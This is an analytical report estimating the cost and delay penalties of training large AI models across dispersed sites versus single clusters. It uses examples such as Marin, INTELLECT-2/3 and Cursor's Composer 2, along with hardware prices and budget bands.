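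Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model that uses 23 billion of its weights for each token. The plan was to train it on 18 trillion tokens and finish pretraining on 1 December. 虎嗅网's *535B大模型“直播”训练三个月* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, reports that the run uses 11 Nvidia GB200 NVL72 racks for about three months. The total compute is about 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly a quarter of the European Union's threshold.

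Each rack holds 72 chips, so the run has 792. In 100 days they provide 1.9 million chip-hours, which implies that each chip performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second (own calculations). Covenant-72B's chips, from the same generation, achieved 5.3 × 10^14 over the internet. Mixture-of-experts models are hard to run efficiently because each token has to travel to the chips that hold the parts of the model that will process it, and then back. Marin is therefore a realistic baseline but not the cheapest possible one.

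Prices depend on whether the developer buys or rents. Data Gravity's *How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost?* (2026), on the website of the investment firm Wing, gives $2.8 million to $3.4 million for a GB200 rack. Recent purchase orders for its successor, the GB300, show just under $5.0 million per rack, or about $5.7 million installed and connected. These orders were small, and the largest buyers probably pay less. For rentals, GPUTable's *Live Cloud GPU Prices* listed the GB200 from $6.22 per chip-hour in September. Data Gravity puts the usual listed price at around $10.50 and says that long commitments cost much less.

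| | Marin (2.7 × 10^24 FLOP) | Same efficiency at 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Own GB200 racks | $3.2M | $12M |
| Own GB300 racks | $4.4M | $16M |
| Rent GB200s at $6.22 | $12M | $44M |
| Rent GB200s at $10.50 | $20M | $74M |

The costs in the table are this report's own calculations. The rows for owners include 100 days of the yearly cost of each rack, which is the installed price spread over five years plus $318,000 for space and power. These figures are based on the assumptions that installation adds $0.7 million to the price of a GB200 rack, as it does for a GB300 rack, and that the GB300 is no faster than the GB200.

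The Marin figure can be checked against a larger run, Meta's Llama 3.1, which used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP on 16,384 H100s. That would take 67 days if each H100 did 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. At Rahman's hardware prices and with the same five-year life, the run used up about $0.8 million of hardware per 10^24 FLOP, almost the same as Marin (own calculations).

Rahman's figure for 100-megabit links is a cost multiplier of 3, before any loss from over-training. At that multiplier, matching the model from a colocated run of 10^25 FLOP would cost the owner $36 million instead of $12 million, and the renter $131 million instead of $44 million. At a multiplier of 10, the costs would be $120 million and $438 million (own calculations).

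An owner who can't use or sell the racks afterwards would pay far more than these figures, because 41 GB200 racks would cost about $155 million to buy and install. Running for 740 days instead of 100 would require fewer racks and cut that to about $21 million (own calculations). That is still twice the $10 million implied by Rahman's assumptions, mainly because he expects chips to run much more efficiently than Marin's do. His dollar figures may therefore be too low for both kinds of run, even if the ratio between them is right.

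### Dearer servers, falling rents

Purchase prices are rising because memory is scarce. According to *Nvidia AI server prices are rising more than 15%* (Stanciuc, 2026), Nvidia's biggest customers have learned that servers with its AI chips will cost over 15% more from early 2027. *英伟达AI服务器将涨价15%！1GW数据中心成本激增50亿美元* (衡宇, 2026) relays reports of a 17% rise for some systems. That would raise the price of a rack of Vera Rubin, Nvidia's next generation, from about $7 million to $8 million, and add at least $5 billion to the cost of a one-gigawatt data centre. In November, *AI server makers hike prices up to 45%* (Ferreira, 2026) reported that some server makers had raised prices by as much as 45%, months after customers signed contracts.

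A general price rise makes both kinds of run more expensive and leaves the cost multiplier roughly unchanged. A 17% rise in the price of a GB300 rack would raise an owner's cost per chip-hour by about 12%, because installation, space and power would cost the same (own calculation). The memory shortage could raise the cost of dispersed runs slightly more, because DiLoCo needs extra memory at every site. Ordinary computer memory can hold most of the extra data, but Ferreira reports that servers with a lot of it have tripled in price.

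But rents have recently fallen. In late November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus of computing power for rent. The September prices in the table may therefore be too high for December.

The length of the contract matters more than either trend. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that data-centre companies charged about $40 million per megawatt a year on contracts of three to six months, and $9.7 million to $18.7 million on five-year contracts. At 140 kilowatts per rack, that is about $8.90 per chip-hour for the short contracts and $2.20 to $4.20 for the long ones (own calculation). A developer who needs chips for only a few months could therefore pay two to four times as much per hour as one with a five-year contract, whether or not the run is dispersed.

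### Costs the compute multiplier leaves out

Chips cost their owner money even when they are idle. Data Gravity calculates that a GB300 chip costs its owner $2.56 per useful hour if it is busy 90% of the time and $3.84 if it is busy 60% of the time. A dispersed run whose chips were busy only 60% of the time because they were waiting for data would therefore cost 1.5 times as much as a run whose chips were busy 90% of the time, not counting any loss in learning efficiency.

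Space and power make up 18% to 26% of an owner's costs over five years at the rates data centres charge tenants. A longer run doesn't necessarily use more electricity. If a developer takes seven times as long with a seventh of the chips, the run performs the same number of operations and uses roughly the same energy. Rahman's costs cover only hardware. For a 740-day run, Data Gravity's operating costs of $240,000 to $410,000 a year per rack would add 9% to 15% to the installed price (own calculation). The same increase applies to a colocated run of the same length.

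Small sites may also pay more for each unit of electricity. In June 2026, American commercial customers paid an average of 14.2 cents per kilowatt-hour and industrial customers 9.2. For a GB300 rack, the difference would be about 5% of the total five-year cost (own calculation).

Staff and repairs are harder to price. Rahman points out that a single cluster lets one team maintain all the hardware. Suppose a full-time technician costs $150,000 a year (an invented figure). That would add about 10% to the yearly cost of a site with one GB300 rack, but only about 1% if 11 racks shared the technician (own calculations). Few small sites would need anyone full-time. Meta recorded one hardware failure per 50,000 chip-hours for Llama 3.1. At that rate, a run of Marin's size would have about 38 failures. If each needed a $2,000 visit (also an invented figure), the visits would add 2% to the owner's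 $3.2 million (own calculation).

Spare capacity can cost much more than repairs. Reserve sites and rejected work may have increased the operations in the Covenant-72B run by as much as 44%. A single owner would avoid most of that increase, but would still need some spare machines or have to accept a slower run after failures. Even in a colocated cluster, Marin's developers have planned for such problems, and may reduce the planned number of training tokens if hardware faults or delays occur during the first quarter of training.

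| Cost | Estimated size | What dispersal changes |
|---|---|---|
| Space and power | 18–26% of five-year cost | Rises with extra operations and waiting |
| Commercial electricity rates | About 5% of five-year cost | Applies only if small sites pay more |
| Installing and connecting racks | About 12% of installed price | Small sites need less internal networking but more separate installations |
| Technicians | 1–10% (invented wage) | More if each site needs its own |
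| Repair visits | About 2% (invented price) | More travel and longer interruptions |
| Small trial runs beforehand | About 1% of compute for Marin | More if the method is new to the developer |
| Reserve sites and rejected work | Up to 44% more operations | Mainly affects runs open to anyone |

Leaving aside open participation, these items might add 10% or 20% to the cost of a dispersed run relative to a colocated one. That would matter if the compute multiplier were 1.1, but much less if it were 3.

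### What scattered chips and power can save

Cheaper chips can offset the penalty. With a compute multiplier of 3, a dispersed run breaks even when its chips cost a third as much per useful operation as those in the colocated cluster.

Older chips sometimes come close to that on paper. In September, GPUTable listed the PCIe version of the H100 at $1.15 an hour and a GB200 at $6.22. If both performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, as Marin's chips do, the H100 would be 5.4 times cheaper per operation. But an efficient run on GB200s, at 40% of their 16-bit peak, would perform about 10^15 per second on each chip, reducing the H100's advantage to 2.2 times (own calculations). Even 2.2 is too high, because the PCIe version is slower than the standard H100.

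These are also the lowest prices listed, and a developer might find only a few chips at that price. The tracker's lowest price for a standard H100, for example, was 16 cents an hour, and nobody should expect to rent thousands at that rate. A developer training at a single site can also rent older chips, so spreading the training across sites saves money only when the cheap chips are scattered.

Some idle chips are located together. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* cites brokers who say AI start-ups are quietly trying to sublet servers they have committed to renting. A large block of these would suit a colocated run at least as well as a low-communication one.

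Mixing types of chip gives developers more hardware to choose from, and Google's Decoupled DiLoCo has shown that this can work with two generations of Google's chips. In the scenarios Rahman modelled, however, mixed hardware would do no better than uniform hardware.

The savings from spreading a run over many places to find cheaper electricity would not cover even a penalty of 1.1. Data Gravity uses 5 cents per kilowatt-hour as the price of a good long-term deal in a cheap market. Paying that instead of the industrial average would cut a GB300 rack's five-year cost by about 4% (own calculation). The stronger reason to spread out is that one place may not have enough power.

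### Ten gigawatts over 23 sites

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a 10-gigawatt training run. A single site would be hard to find, because the run would draw more power than the largest power plant in the United States can supply. The design places data centres near 23 existing gas plants in the eastern United States, each with roughly 300 to 800 megawatts to spare, and connects them in a ring with 4,800 kilometres of fibre.

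The sites would hold about 51,000 GB200 racks and perform 5 × 10^28 FLOP in 100 days, about 100 times as much as xAI's Grok 4, the largest training run known when Epoch AI wrote. Epoch AI's example is a model with 72 trillion weights, 4 trillion of them active for each token, trained on 2,000 trillion tokens. The sites would synchronise after every batch, so this is ordinary data parallelism and its compute multiplier is 1.

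Whether it would be fast enough depends on the time per batch:

1. Epoch AI estimates that batches could contain 1.1 billion tokens before larger ones stopped helping much. The run would then need about 1.8 million updates, one every 4.8 seconds.
2. For synchronisation to lengthen the run by no more than 5%, each exchange has to take less than about a quarter of a second.
3. A signal takes 24 milliseconds to travel 4,800 kilometres of fibre.
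4. The gradients come to about 1.1 petabits (a petabit is a million gigabits). Sending them takes about 190 milliseconds at 6 petabits per second, for a total of roughly 220.

The run would take at most five days longer than in a single cluster, and the delay would be shorter if the sites sent some of the data while still computing.

Epoch AI finds that a network carrying six petabits per second, 30 times the capacity of the large transatlantic cable MAREA, would cost little compared with the rest of the project. Laying the fibre would cost about $290 million and the switches $120 million. Building the data centres would cost $90 billion and the racks $150 billion, so the network would be 0.5% of construction costs and less than 0.2% of the total (own calculations).

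The network's share of the cost is even smaller at newer prices. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in October that a gigawatt of AI infrastructure costs about $50 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors. At that price, ten gigawatts would cost $500 billion, and the network would be less than 0.1% of that. The server price rise expected in 2027 would add at least $50 billion, over 100 times the cost of the network (own calculations).

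These calculations describe a design that nobody has built, and the low cost of the network doesn't include the difficulty of running it. Epoch AI still expects companies to build the largest single sites they can before spreading a training run across several. Long links add points of failure, and saving progress, scheduling work and synchronising become more complicated. Each site needs its own permits, skilled workers and materials, and fibre that crosses state lines needs permits too. A single campus is also a safer investment because it can run any training method, including future ones that need more communication.

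The wait for electricity could outweigh this penalty. Requests to connect 200 megawatts or more to the American grid take over 55 months to process, and utilities hesitate to build for a single huge customer that might go bankrupt. One study that Epoch AI cites found 76 gigawatts of spare capacity for new data centres, provided they cut their consumption for about 22 hours a year. Companies can generate their own power, but Epoch AI knew of no planned data centre that would produce more than a gigawatt off the grid. It therefore expects companies to use single sites of up to about a gigawatt, and dispersed clusters for runs above 10 gigawatts. For a company facing a four-year wait, dispersing the run could save far more time than the five days it adds.

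### Turning a penalty into a delay

For actors who can't build anything like this, the penalty puts them some distance behind the leading companies. If the compute of the largest runs grows by a factor of G each year, a penalty of k sets a developer back by:

delay in years = ln(k) ÷ ln(G)

A developer who performs as many operations as the leaders but has a compute multiplier of 3 gets a model only as good as one from a colocated run that used a third of the compute. If the leaders' training compute grows fivefold a year, they reached that level ln(3) ÷ ln(5) = 0.68 years earlier, or about 8 months. A multiplier of 10 means a delay of about 17 months (own calculations).

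Fivefold growth fits the recent rates that Rahman uses for spending and for chip performance per dollar, which together give 4.8.

Growth in spending is irrelevant to an actor with a fixed budget. Such an actor must wait until a dispersed run can produce what a colocated run could produce today for the same money. Cheaper computing and better training methods both shorten the wait. The table gives the delay for three sizes of penalty. The first column of figures is the growth per year, and the delays are this report's own calculations.

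| Actor's situation | Growth | 1.25× penalty | 3× penalty | 10× penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps pace with the largest runs | 5× | 2 months | 8 months | 17 months |
| Fixed budget, chips and methods improve | 4.1× | 2 months | 9 months | 20 months |
| Fixed budget, only chips improve | 1.37× | 9 months | 3.5 years | 7.3 years |
| Fixed share of all Nvidia computing power | 2.3× | 3 months | 16 months | 2.8 years |
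| Fixed budget under the proposed treaty | 1.6× | 6 months | 2.4 years | 5 years |

The figure of 4.1 is 1.37 times 3, the yearly improvement factor that Rahman assumes for methods. The figure of 2.3 is Epoch AI's growth rate for installed Nvidia computing power. The last row uses Rahman's guesses for chips and methods under the treaty.

Access to new training methods makes the biggest difference to an actor with a fixed budget. An actor who can use the leading companies' improvements makes up for a threefold penalty in nine months, while one who benefits only from cheaper chips needs three and a half years. Most small developers are probably somewhere in between, because companies publish some methods and keep others secret.

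The improvement rate for chips, 1.37 times a year, may also be too optimistic at the moment. A 17% price rise cancels about six months of improvement at that rate (own calculation: ln(1.17) ÷ ln(1.37) = 0.5 years). Falling rents would have the opposite effect for developers who rent their hardware.

### When the conversion misleads

The conversion assumes a constant penalty, but the penalty grows as a developer adds sites. If a developer increased its training operations fivefold each year by adding sites of the same power, the formula fitted to Google's results implies that the compute of an equally good colocated run would grow only 3.4-fold a year. The developer would fall about three months further behind the leaders every year (own calculation).

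A fixed budget has a similar effect. The 9 months in the table is how long the actor waits for one particular level of quality, not a constant lag behind the frontier. Even with no penalty, an actor with a fixed budget would fall further behind over time.

The conversion also leaves out the length of the training run. A developer with few chips may choose a 740-day run, which would finish 21 months after a 100-day run that started on the same day. That is longer than the 17-month delay from a tenfold penalty. If the slower run also produces a worse model, the two delays add up.

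## Which stages of model development largely escape the penalty?

The losses described so far arise mainly in pretraining, where every site changes the weights and the changes then have to be combined into one version. Post-training then turns the model into a useful assistant or problem-solver. Much of this stage is now reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Generating the attempts takes most of the computing, and sites can do it without exchanging anything.

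### Asynchronous reinforcement learning

A dispersed run of this kind has one trainer, which is a colocated cluster that updates the weights, and any number of generating sites.

1. The trainer sends out its latest weights.
2. Each generating site downloads them and writes several attempts at each problem it receives.
3. A program scores the attempts, for example by checking an answer or running code against a set of tests.
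4. The sites send the attempts and scores to the trainer.
5. The trainer compares each attempt with the others at the same problem and updates the weights.

Suppose a site makes 16 attempts at a problem and 4 are correct. If a correct attempt scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the average score is 0.25. Subtracting that average from each score gives +0.75 for a correct attempt and −0.25 for a wrong one (own calculation). The update makes the correct attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 attempts succeed or all fail, every value is zero and that problem contributes nothing to the update.

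In the synchronous version, the sites stop after sending their attempts and wait for new weights. In the asynchronous version, they keep generating attempts with the old weights, so the trainer learns from the attempts of a slightly outdated model. Epoch AI puts the usual delay at two to five steps. If new weights arrive within that time, neither the sites nor the trainer has to wait for the transfer.

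Only one copy of the model is being trained, so there are no replicas to drift apart. Adding sites produces more attempts without raising the compute multiplier, whereas in DiLoCo more sites do raise it. A site that generates attempts also needs much less memory, about 64 GB to hold a model of 32 billion weights at 16 bits each, compared with 640 GB for a full DiLoCo replica (own calculation, excluding working memory in both cases).

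### INTELLECT-2

Prime Intellect tested this arrangement in 2025 on a model with 32 billion weights. The company ran the trainer on its own trusted cluster and let anyone contribute generating machines (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025, *INTELLECT-2*). These machines performed about 4.5 times as many operations as the trainer.

At each step, the trainer sent 62 GB of weights to every machine, which took 14 minutes on average (about 590 megabits per second). The machines sent back far less data. Even if all 4,096 attempts in a step had been 10,000 tokens long, they would have totaled about 0.16 GB (own calculation at 4 bytes per token).

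The trainer took 21 or 22 minutes per step, so the 14-minute transfer fitted within that time. But in the main run, the generating machines needed 29 minutes to produce enough checked attempts for the next step. These times suggest that the trainer was idle for about 8 minutes in every 29 (own calculation), although Jaghouar and colleagues describe the overlap as nearly perfect. Any such wait came from having too few generating machines, so it would have been just as long in a colocated cluster with the same division of chips.

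Open participation also added less overhead to INTELLECT-2 than to the Covenant-72B run, which rejected 31% of its updates. INTELLECT-2's machines attached a compact record of their calculations to each attempt, which slowed them by about 1%. The organisers could check a sample of these records in about a minute.

The evidence on quality is weaker. INTELLECT-2 started from QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, and improved on it by 0.1 to 2.2 points on four tests of mathematics, programming and science, but scored 1.9 points lower on following instructions. Jaghouar and colleagues say the gains were small because QwQ-32B had already had extensive reinforcement learning. Kryś and colleagues cite outside tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than QwQ-32B, but say it is unclear whether dispersal was the cause. Nobody trained a colocated version for comparison.

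### Sending only the weights that changed

INTELLECT-2 sent the whole model at every step. Later systems send far less, because most of the weights that the sites use stay exactly the same after one step of reinforcement learning.

The reason is rounding. Reinforcement learning typically uses a learning rate of around 0.000001, about a hundredth of the rate in pretraining, and the sites generate outputs using weights rounded to 16 bits. Near 0.02, neighbouring values in the usual 16-bit format are about 0.00012 apart. If each step moved a weight of that size by 0.000001 in the same direction, its rounded value would change only once in about 120 steps, so about 0.8% of such weights would change in each step (own calculation).

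*AuroraRL* (Ruan, Luo and colleagues, 2026) measured something close to that. About 1% of the weights changed per step in a model with 8 billion weights, and just under 2% in one with 72 billion. Its system sends only the new values and their positions, which made transfers 79 times smaller for the 8-billion-weight model. Every site still ends up with exactly the weights it would have received in a full transfer. *SparseRL-Sync* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) estimates a reduction of about 100 times for a similar method, and *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) achieved a reduction of more than 100 times in a test over the public internet.

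Ruan and colleagues trained models of 4 to 14 billion weights in up to four regions. Their speed was within 8.91% of an ideal run in one data centre, a time multiplier of about 1.1 (own calculation: 1 ÷ 0.911). They also processed 1.21 to 1.59 times as many tokens per dollar as a reserved cluster, a cost multiplier of 0.63 to 0.83 (own calculation). Part of that saving comes from renting chips without a very fast network. One provider charged $39 an hour for 16 H100s with such a network and $31 without, so a developer could get some of the saving by renting the cheaper chips in one place.

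Cursor, which makes a programming tool, used the same idea in a much larger run. It trained its Composer 2 model from Kimi K2.5, an open model with 1.04 trillion weights from the Chinese company Moonshot. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes using chips in three regions, with generating clusters in the United States and Europe. After every step, the trainer uploaded the changes to the weights to ordinary cloud storage, and each cluster downloaded them. The changes came to "a handful of gigabytes", compared with about 2,080 GB for a full copy at 16 bits (own calculation). At 1 gigabit per second, 5 GB takes 40 seconds to send, and the full copy would take 4.6 hours (own calculation).

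Cursor uploaded the changes in the background, so the trainer did not have to stop. The company gives no comparison with a colocated run, so the exact penalty is unknown, but it used this arrangement for a commercial product, Composer 2. The model scored 61.3 on Cursor's own programming benchmark, compared with 36.0 for Kimi K2.5.

### What outdated weights cost

Before training INTELLECT-2, Jaghouar and colleagues used a model with 1.5 billion weights to compare synchronous training with delays of up to four steps. The model's rewards rose at the same rate in every case. But the model was small and wrote short answers, and the team later found that larger models were less stable to train in general.

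Longer delays can do serious harm with the wrong algorithm. Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-3*, tested two algorithms with a delay of eight steps, and one kept learning while the other collapsed. Ruan and colleagues argue that delays of several steps reduce quality, and limit their own to one step. Cursor also tries to keep delays short, and lets its generating machines switch to new weights in the middle of an attempt.

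Nobody has published a compute multiplier for this loss in a large model. Distance causes only part of the loss, because developers also use outdated weights in colocated clusters to avoid leaving chips idle while the slowest attempts finish.

### Why did INTELLECT-3 use one cluster?

Prime Intellect had already shown that dispersed reinforcement learning worked when it released INTELLECT-3, a 106-billion-parameter model, in late 2025. Yet it trained the model over two months in a single cluster of 512 H200 chips with very fast links. The reinforcement learning stage used 16 eight-chip machines for training and 44 for generating outputs.

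Slow links alone don't explain the choice. A full copy of the model at 16 bits is 212 GB and would take 48 minutes to send at INTELLECT-2's speed. A training step took about 25 minutes, so the weights would have arrived about two steps late. Sending only the changes to the weights would have cut the transfer to well under a minute (own calculations).

The company plausibly had other reasons to use a single cluster. Few volunteers have a machine that can hold 212 GB of weights. The run also included a stage of ordinary fine-tuning across the whole cluster, which needs the same frequent exchanges as pretraining. In its own cluster, the company didn't have to check strangers' work. The choice suggests that even a specialist in dispersed training prefers a single cluster when it can get one large enough. Cursor used dispersed reinforcement learning a few months later on a model ten times larger,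 so the choice isn't evidence that the method fails at this scale.

### Starting from open weights

INTELLECT-2, INTELLECT-3 and Composer 2 all began with a model that another company had pretrained and released. A developer who does this pays nothing for pretraining and so avoids the penalty at that stage.

After pretraining, the stage that needs the least compute is often distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written answers. INTELLECT-3 first trained on about 217 billion tokens, mostly reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. With 12 billion weights active per token, that took about 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly a quarter of the compute used to pretrain INTELLECT-1 (own calculation). INTELLECT-3 later scored 1 to 8 points higher on all six reported tests than the version GLM-4.5-Air's developer had post-trained from the same starting model.

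Open models are now close to the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared them on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, and the leading closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. A closed model had first reached Kimi's level 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

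Other measures show a wider gap. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average of four months for early 2026, and six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, which developers cannot train for as easily. All these figures compare released models, and companies may have stronger unreleased ones.

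A threefold compute penalty sets back a developer who otherwise keeps pace with the largest runs by about eight months. Starting from an open model means a shorter delay on most of these measures, and it also costs far less.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer wants a model whose pretraining would take 10^25 FLOP in a colocated cluster, followed by as much post-training as INTELLECT-3 had. In this example, dispersal multiplies the cost of pretraining by 3, the figure derived from Rahman's model for small sites before any loss from over-training. It multiplies the cost of post-training by 1.1, the figure from Ruan and colleagues' test. Each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second in pretraining and rents for $2 an hour, about the lowest price Ruan and colleagues list for an H100 in a reserved cluster.

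| | Colocated | Dispersed | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 6.9M chip-hours | 20.8M chip-hours | $28M |
| Post-training | 0.74M chip-hours | 0.81M chip-hours | $0.15M |
| Full run | $15M | $43M | $28M |
| Open model, post-training only | $1.5M | $1.6M | $0.15M |

Starting from an open model cuts the cost of the dispersed route by 96% and almost eliminates the penalty. Post-training takes about 737,000 chip-hours (512 chips for 60 days), including INTELLECT-3's trial runs. These figures are this report's own calculations.

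Fine-tuning would incur the same penalty as pretraining if the developer dispersed it too, but the stage is small. At a multiplier of 3, fine-tuning INTELLECT-3 on its 217 billion tokens would take about 22,000 extra chip-hours, or $43,000 (own calculation).

### When post-training is the larger part

The example depends on post-training taking a small share of the compute, which is no longer always true. For Composer 2.5, the successor to Composer 2, Cursor started from the same Kimi model but used 85% of the total compute for its own training, according to Handy AI's *Model Drop*. With that split and the same multipliers, starting from an open model would cut the cost of a dispersed run by only about a third (own calculation: pretraining costs 0.15 × 3 = 0.45 and post-training 0.85 × 1.1 = 0.94, so the saving is 0.45 ÷ 1.39).

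Cursor's own training also used a large amount of compute in absolute terms. Digital Applied (2026) reports that Kimi K2.5 has 32 billion active weights and trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, which would take about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. If that was 15% of the total compute, Cursor's 85% was about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP. Build Fast with AI splits the 15% equally between Kimi K2 and K2.5, so if the token count covers only K2, Cursor's share doubles to 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP (own calculations). Both estimates are above the European Union's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but they rest on second-hand reports.

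A run of that size would still need a large colocated cluster. If Cursor had divided its training compute as INTELLECT-2 did, the trainer alone would have used 3 to 6 × 10^24 FLOP, more than Marin's whole pretraining run (own calculation). Developers could spread the trainer over several sites with a method like DiLoCo, but that would bring back some of the pretraining penalty.

The generating sites are also getting harder to supply as models grow. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion weights, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). Even at 4 bits each, these would take up 1.5 terabytes, or fill more than 60 graphics cards with 24 GB each (own calculation). Volunteers with ordinary machines could contribute only by splitting the model between them or working on a smaller, weaker model.

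This route also depends on other companies' decisions. Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and released the weights on 4 November, but it has no obligation to release the next model's weights. Kryś and colleagues note that dispersed training would matter more if the companies that now release weights stopped, because pretraining would then be the only way to get a comparable model without restrictions.

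Cursor has moved away from open models. Its chief executive, Michael Truell, told customers that the company was training a model from scratch in xAI's Colossus data centre, 鲍 reports in *SpaceX与Cursor最快本周三发布联合AI模型，剑指Opus 4.8及GPT-5.5*.

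## Which actors can absorb the penalty, and which are priced out?

The penalty prices out only those actors that could have afforded the same run in a single cluster. If a colocated run costs B and the cost multiplier is k, an equally good dispersed run costs k × B, so the penalty excludes actors with budgets between B and k × B. For example, if B is $10 million and k is 3, it excludes actors with between $10 million and $30 million.

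### The excluded band at three sizes

The table uses Rahman's hardware prices and his 740-day limit, under which a colocated run costs about $1 million per 10^24 FLOP. "Small sites" are those he models, which each cost less than $1 million and use a 100-megabit connection. For a few large sites on dedicated fibre, the table uses an assumed multiplier of 1.1, which allows for a delay of about 5% and some extra overhead.

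| Model as good as a colocated run of | Colocated cost (B) | Band for a few large sites | Band for small sites, ignoring over-training | Band for small sites, counting over-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | $1M | $1M–$1.1M | $1M–$1.2M | $1M–$1.3M |
| 10^25 FLOP | $10M | $10M–$11M | $10M–$31M | $10M–$220M |
| 10^26 FLOP | $100M | $100M–$110M | $100M–$3.8B | $100M to above $3.8B |

The bands are this report's own calculations. The upper limit in the last row is unknown because the most expensive run that Rahman models costs $3.8 billion and would produce a model only as good as one from a colocated run of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

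The penalty prices out almost nobody at 10^24 FLOP, but at 10^26 FLOP it prices out anyone who has to use small sites and has less than several billion dollars.

Developers often pay more than these baseline costs. A run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 694,000 chip-hours if each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, the rate Marin's chips achieve. The technology site Digital Citizen reported in 2026 that an H100 rented for $2 to $3 an hour, which puts the run at $1.4 million to $2.1 million (own calculation). In November, the median listed price in Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* was $1.60 for chips released between 2020 and 2023, some of which are slower than the H100, and $5.45 for the newest chips.

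A short deadline also raises the cost for an owner, because finishing within Epoch AI's limit of about nine months, instead of 740 days, takes 2.7 times as many chips (own calculation). If B rises and k stays the same, both ends of the band rise in proportion, so the penalty may exclude different actors.

### Budgets under $1 million

An individual or small group with less than $1 million has little reason to spread its own training run across sites, because all the chips it can buy would fit in one place, where the multiplier is 1. One of Rahman's small sites costs about $0.8 million and could perform roughly 8 × 10^23 operations in 740 days (own calculation from his two-site run).

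These groups could pool their compute to take part in something larger, but the price of joining varies enormously. The eight B200s that each Covenant-72B site needed cost about $50 an hour. Macrocosmos, which has a rival system, argues in its post *Orion-100B* that "almost no one can join" on those terms. One site would have cost around $97,000 for the full run of about 81 days. An average of 24.4 sites submitted work each round, and that many would have cost $2.4 million over the run, or about $5 million per 10^24 FLOP (own calculations from the tokens and time per round).

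Macrocosmos reduced the entry price by splitting each replica among many participants. Its Orion-100B model has 100 billion weights and was trained on 48 A100s, an older Nvidia chip, in five American data centres. *Macrocosmos’ Orion-100B Raises the Ceiling for Decentralized AI Training*, an article on the cryptocurrency news site TAO Daily, prices each participant's single chip at $1.25 an hour, or about $2,400 over 81 days. It also reports that training ran at about 65% of centralised speed, which is a time multiplier of 1.5 (own calculations).

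Orion-100B has more weights than Covenant-72B but almost certainly took less compute to train. Even if all 48 chips had run at their theoretical maximum for 100 days, they would have performed 1.3 × 10^23 operations, about a quarter of Covenant-72B's total (own calculation). A low entry price lets more people join, but the pool would need thousands of them to have much computing power.

### $1 million to $30 million

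Universities and small companies can afford runs around 10^24 FLOP, and those that have recently trained at this scale chose a single cluster. Marin's run would cost about $12 million at the lower of the two GB200 rental prices used earlier. Open Athena received the computing as a gift from the Jen-Hsun and Lori Huang Foundation, so the project's own budget is a poor guide to what it could train.

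Arcee AI, a San Francisco company, paid for its own training run. According to VentureBeat, it has 30 staff and had raised just under $50 million when it committed $20 million to its Trinity Large model in early 2026. The Decoder, a news site, reports that the run used 2,048 B300 chips for 33 days. The model uses 13 billion of its 400 billion weights for each token and trained on 17 trillion tokens, according to the newsletter Interconnects. The run therefore took about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, at a cost of $15 million per 10^24 FLOP (own calculations).

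This is 15 times the baseline in the table. The price comes to $12 per chip-hour, around twice what Digital Citizen reports for a B200, so the $20 million may have paid for more than the final run's chips. Each chip also performed about 2.3 × 10^14 useful operations per second, little more than half the rate of Marin's chips (own calculations).

With a multiplier of 1.3, a dispersed version of Arcee's run would have cost $26 million instead of $20 million. The company could have afforded this, but it would have used more than half of all the money it had raised. A colocated run of 10^25 FLOP would cost $150 million at Arcee's rate, three times the company's total funding (own calculations). Arcee therefore could not afford a run that size even without the penalty for dispersal.

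The penalty matters more to an actor that trains as cheaply as Rahman assumes. With $30 million, that actor could train a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in one cluster. If it spent the same money on training across small sites, the model would be only as good as one trained with about 6 × 10^24 FLOP in one cluster.

### $30 million to $500 million

Nous Research, which developed DisTrO, belongs to this group. It raised $90 million in October 2026 (Dina, 2026, *Nous Research raises $90M to bring Hermes AI agent to businesses*), a sum its chief executive, Dillon Rolnick, called "modest in modern fundraising". The money is for selling its Hermes agent to businesses, so at most part of it will pay for training.

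Spending all $90 million on hardware would pay for almost exactly the run in Rahman's GPT-4 row. Spread across small sites, that run would produce a model as good as one trained with 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP in a single cluster. The same money could pay for 9 × 10^25 FLOP in a single cluster (own calculation). Other companies that specialise in pooled training have had much less to spend. Kryś and colleagues estimated that six of them, including Nous, had raised about $145 million in total by mid-2025. Even their combined funding falls inside the excluded band for a 10^25 FLOP model if over-training counts as a loss.

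These companies can avoid small sites by renting a cluster, or two medium-sized ones with a fast link. WEKA's *Scaling AI Across Sites* (2026) advertises a system from the cloud company WhiteFiber that joins data centres across 83 kilometres of dark fibre. It carries 136 terabits per second, with a round trip of 0.9 milliseconds. At that speed, two sites could exchange a full 32-bit gradient for a model of DeepSeek-V3's size in about 0.16 seconds (own calculation). They could synchronise after every batch with almost no waiting and no loss of quality.

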